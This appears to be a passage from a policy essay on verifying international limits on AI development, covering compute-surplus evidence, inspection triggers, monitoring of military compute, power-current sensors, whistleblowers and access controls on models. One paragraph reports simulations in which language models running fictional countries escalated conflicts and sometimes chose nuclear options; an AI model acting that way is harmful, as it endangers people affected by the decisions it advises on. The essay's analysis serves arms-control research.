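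| Compliant states with a surplus | Violators with a surplus | Chance of a violation after seeing a surplus | Chance after seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 30% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 84% | 13% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 89% | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| 80% | 96% | 5.9% | 1.2% |

In the last row, a surplus is as weak a sign of a large run as it was of the violation that needed a few servers. Finding no surplus is as reassuring as before, but happens much less often. An analyst could clear 90% of compliant states this way without the boom, but only 20% at its height.

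A violator can also avoid showing a surplus by cutting back civilian work or exaggerating how much computing that work needs. If half of the violators who would have shown a surplus did this, only 40% of violators would show one. In the original example, seeing a surplus would then raise the chance of a violation to 17% instead of 30%, and seeing none would lower it only to 3.4%, nearly three times the earlier figure.

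### Surplus as a reason to inspect

Capacity evidence could still help inspectors decide where to look. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), which draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties, proposes that unusual computing data should trigger an inspection automatically, without any state having to make an accusation. According to the paper, states have not requested challenge inspections in the past when a great power protected the violator. MIRI's draft could have the same problem, because the United States or China could block an inspection of its own laboratories.

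Suppose a treaty has 100 members and five of them are carrying out large banned runs. With the first set of invented numbers, a surplus would trigger inspections of four violators and nine or ten compliant states, so about one inspection in three would find a violation. If half of the compliant states had a surplus, the rate would fall to about one in twelve. Inspectors could probably accept either rate if the visits were routine and nobody treated them as an accusation.

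The trigger would work badly for small violations. If the five violators each used a few servers, the inspectors would visit about ten states and most likely find no violator among them. On average, they would miss more than four of the five.

### Compute as the best thing to monitor

The UN Scientific Advisory Board and the RAND researchers who wrote with Baker both treat compute as the most promising thing to monitor, because frontier training needs so much of it. Baker and colleagues add that, of the things an AI developer needs, only high-end chips are both specialised and bulky. Datasets and algorithms take up almost no physical space. Power plants are large, but electricity has many other uses. Skilled researchers are easier to find than an algorithm, but they also do other work.

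Lamberth and Scharre (2023) argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that controls on large-scale compute can work even if they leak, because a violator has to collect a great many chips before they are useful. A smuggler who gets a hundred chips past the controls still has far too few to train a leading model.

These arguments are sound for the work they were meant to cover. The smallest jobs that Baker and colleagues consider, perhaps 2,000 H100s running for three months, would use about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP on MIRI's assumptions, or 15 times the draft treaty's limit. The RAND researchers say it is not clear that a frontier model has to be used at scale to be dangerous. For small violations, the argument about leaks supports the opposite conclusion, since a hundred smuggled chips are more than enough for algorithm research or a targeting program.

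Capacity evidence would be most useful for enforcing a limit on capacity itself. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would cap processing speed, at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. Baker and colleagues point out that to verify a cap on compute ownership, inspectors only have to rule out undeclared clusters. Inspectors don't need to know what the chips are doing, so the owner doesn't have to reveal any secrets.

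But such a cap would also restrict civilian work, and it would not prevent smaller violations. A cluster at the lower ceiling could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in about 28 hours.

Without a cap on ownership, inspectors would have to connect compute totals to particular jobs. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that checking only a model's total training FLOP, or the share of chips used for training, would probably not be enough.

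### The proposal to monitor military compute

Several researchers have suggested using compute to verify limits on military AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) proposes tracking how much compute each country uses to develop military AI, much as inspectors track nuclear material. Fujimoto and Benz work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States but write in a personal capacity. Help Net Security described their plan in June 2026 in *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*.

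One plan would monitor only military systems, to avoid the objections to monitoring all AI, such as harm to privacy and innovation. It depends on the hypothesis that compute is more closely related to particular risks in military applications than in AI generally, which its proponents say needs testing. If research confirmed this, states could limit those risks by limiting military compute.

Publicly documented military systems give this hypothesis little support. Lavender, which helped the Israeli army choose whom to attack, probably needs far less compute than the Pentagon's chatbot, which helps staff with office work. But this is a small sample of existing systems, and the relationship could be stronger for the tactical and strategic planning that Fujimoto and Benz also want to study.

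The experiments they cite on strategic decisions create a different problem for the plan. In one, researchers put five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of simulated countries. All five tended to escalate conflicts, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. A later study of twelve newer models found that better reasoning did not remove the danger. But these were ordinary commercial models trained by civilian companies, so a military that used one to advise its commanders would need very little compute of its own. A limit addressing this risk would have to cover the civilian companies, which Fujimoto and Benz hoped to avoid.

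It would also be hard to say which chips are military. Fujimoto and Benz define a military system as one that a state's armed forces develop, operate or use. But the PLA rents time in civilian data centres and uses models from civilian developers. Help Net Security notes that civilian and military models can look the same. If inspectors monitored only military chips, a violator could move its work to civilian ones.

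*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that states might often trust their intelligence services to find the important military sites, but acknowledges that some dangerous military uses may not need an easily detected facility. Ruling those out might require checks on all civilian computing, which would go beyond the limited regime that Fujimoto and Benz proposed.

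Panda distinguishes between checking that a civilian nuclear programme stays civilian, which the International Atomic Energy Agency does, and checking that rivals keep to agreed limits on their weapons. Nuclear inspectors usually do only one of these jobs at a time. Monitoring military compute would involve both, since inspectors would have to count the military's own chips and also find civilian chips used for military work.

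Military sites would be difficult to inspect. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities, where inspectors might see other secrets, but a regime for military AI would send inspectors to those facilities.

Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge much of this. They compare military AI with biological weapons, for which states have failed to agree on formal verification after decades of talks, and expect AI to be even harder. The most useful part of their plan may be the modest proposal that states declare their largest military clusters, so that a rival who discovered one would have less reason to assume the worst. Declarations would help with a classified cluster of 180,000 H100-equivalents, but not with a laboratory that has sixteen H100-equivalents.

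Lamberth and Scharre give a better account of how to verify limits on military uses. They consider four methods: intrusive inspections, rules about a weapon's visible physical features, rules about its behaviour, and restrictions on compute. They think compute controls work best when someone is training a large model and much less well once the model exists. Most military uses begin after training, so a ban on them would have to depend mainly on the other three methods.

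Lamberth and Scharre's suggestion to regulate physical features would avoid the need to inspect software. If states were worried about swarms of small autonomous drones, they could ban all small armed drones, because outsiders can see a drone's size but not its code. Cold War treaties similarly banned or limited whole classes of missiles, rather than only those with nuclear warheads. But a broad rule also bans many weapons that nobody was worried about. Ukraine, for example, would be very unlikely to give up its attack drones just to assure others that they were not autonomous. Lamberth and Scharre themselves observe that arms control works best for weapons that are not especially valuable.

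### Closer monitoring and state secrets

Inspectors could try to compensate for weak capacity evidence by watching the chips more closely. Daley (2026) warns in *Proving the Negative* that each additional measure of assurance may expose valuable secrets. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. Better analysis of the monitoring data would catch more violations, but it would let inspectors infer more about unrelated work. If the states withheld data to prevent this, some doubt would remain, which domestic opponents of the agreement could use to demand more inspections.

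Daley's historical example is the failed attempt in 1963 to ban all nuclear tests, including underground ones. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Daley argues that both numbers reflected political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, rather than technical findings. Deciding whether the 1.2% chance of a violation in the worked example is low enough requires the same kind of judgement, because no calculation can settle it.

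The smaller the violation that inspectors want to catch, the more of a data centre's logged work they have to sample, and each sample may expose some of the owner's secrets. To catch violations that fit on a few chips, inspectors would have to check nearly all of the work, so a government would have to give up most of its secrets to prove that it had committed no violations that small.

Some sensors may detect violations while exposing less data. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured the electric current flowing into a chip with a coil around the cable, which does not read any data. A program learned what the current looks like when the chip is idle or running a model, and flagged anything unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows in which the chip was training, even when Kimpson used five methods to disguise the work.

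This result is encouraging for bans on training because inspectors need no examples of forbidden work and no help from the operator with the measurements. But they need a trustworthy recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the program raised the alarm during 99.97% of legitimate idle periods. Inspectors would notice that kind of mistake at once, but a corrupted recording could undermine the method. The experiment also used only 23.4 hours of data, and a government with years to prepare might find a disguise that Kimpson did not try.

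The method would do little to enforce a ban on military uses. A targeting program or an AI-run cyberattack mostly involves running a finished model, which the detection program learned to treat as normal. Telling a forbidden answer from a permitted one would require looking at the data, which would bring back Daley's problem.

### Other evidence for small violations

An agreement that forbids work on a few chips needs evidence that does not depend on the number of chips.

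**Inspecting models and code.** Inspectors with access to a drone's software might find a mode that lets it attack without a pilot, and those with access to a laboratory's code might find a banned training method, but they would have to understand what they were looking at. Inspectors under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles could tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a similar permitted one by measuring neutrons. Fujimoto and Benz say that AI has no equivalent test, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board considers current techniques for understanding how a model works internally inadequate for verification.

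The main weakness is that a state can change the software after the inspectors leave. Lamberth and Scharre suggest storing the approved code in hardware that nobody can rewrite, or installing devices that report every change. The second option could be dangerous in a crisis, because an ordinary update might look like a violation.

Permanent inspectors would make it harder to swap software unnoticed. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing them alongside laboratory and data-centre staff. It argues that an unapproved training run would then be about as hard to hide as a plane taking off in front of an air-traffic controller. That seems plausible for a large run, but a researcher with one server can work in a building that has no inspectors.

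**Whistleblowers.** An informant can reveal a project of any size, but small projects have few potential informants. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99^287, or 94%. For a team of five, it would be 5%.

The 1% figure is invented and may be far too high for a police state, as the long-hidden Soviet biological weapons programme suggests. People who work on secret weapons are usually loyal or afraid, and governments choose them partly for that reason.

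Suppose, with more invented numbers, that an informant comes forward in 20% of small violations and that 1% of compliant states face a convincing but false claim. A report raises the chance of a violation from 5% to 51%, while silence lowers it only to 4.1%. Informants can therefore provide much stronger evidence of a small violation than a chip count can, but a government cannot use their silence to show its innocence.

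**Observed use.** States could regulate how an AI system behaves without asking how it works. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of rules for how autonomous ships should act near other vessels, and other navies could see whether a ship obeyed. For drones and cyberattacks, outsiders can examine wreckage or the victims' computer logs.

This evidence usually arrives after the harm has happened. A military could obey the rules throughout peacetime and install different software when a war begins. Some uses, such as an AI system that advises on launching nuclear weapons, may never be visible from outside. Research and biological design also leave nothing to observe until somebody uses the results.

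**Controlling access to strong models.** Several of the low-compute activities in the first table depend on a model that took a lot of compute to train. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that export controls on chips may need matching controls on models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Baker and colleagues describe a technical version, in which the model stays encrypted and only monitored chips can decrypt it. Even a small violation would then have to take place on hardware that inspectors could watch.

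Chips could also block certain jobs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests devices that prevent training on dangerous biological data, so that such work could happen only in controlled facilities. More speculatively, it suggests a device might lock itself if it detected that it was operating a military drone.

No one can take back a model after its release, and keeping models secret has not worked well either. Meta tried to limit access to its first Llama model in 2023, but somebody leaked it online. Lamberth and Scharre report that open equivalents of GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E appeared 14 and 15 months after the originals.

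Access controls would also do little to restrain a government with a leading developer on its own territory. They are more promising against smaller states and private groups, and for models that nobody has trained yet. They would mostly fail to restrict targeting software, because it does not depend on a strong model.
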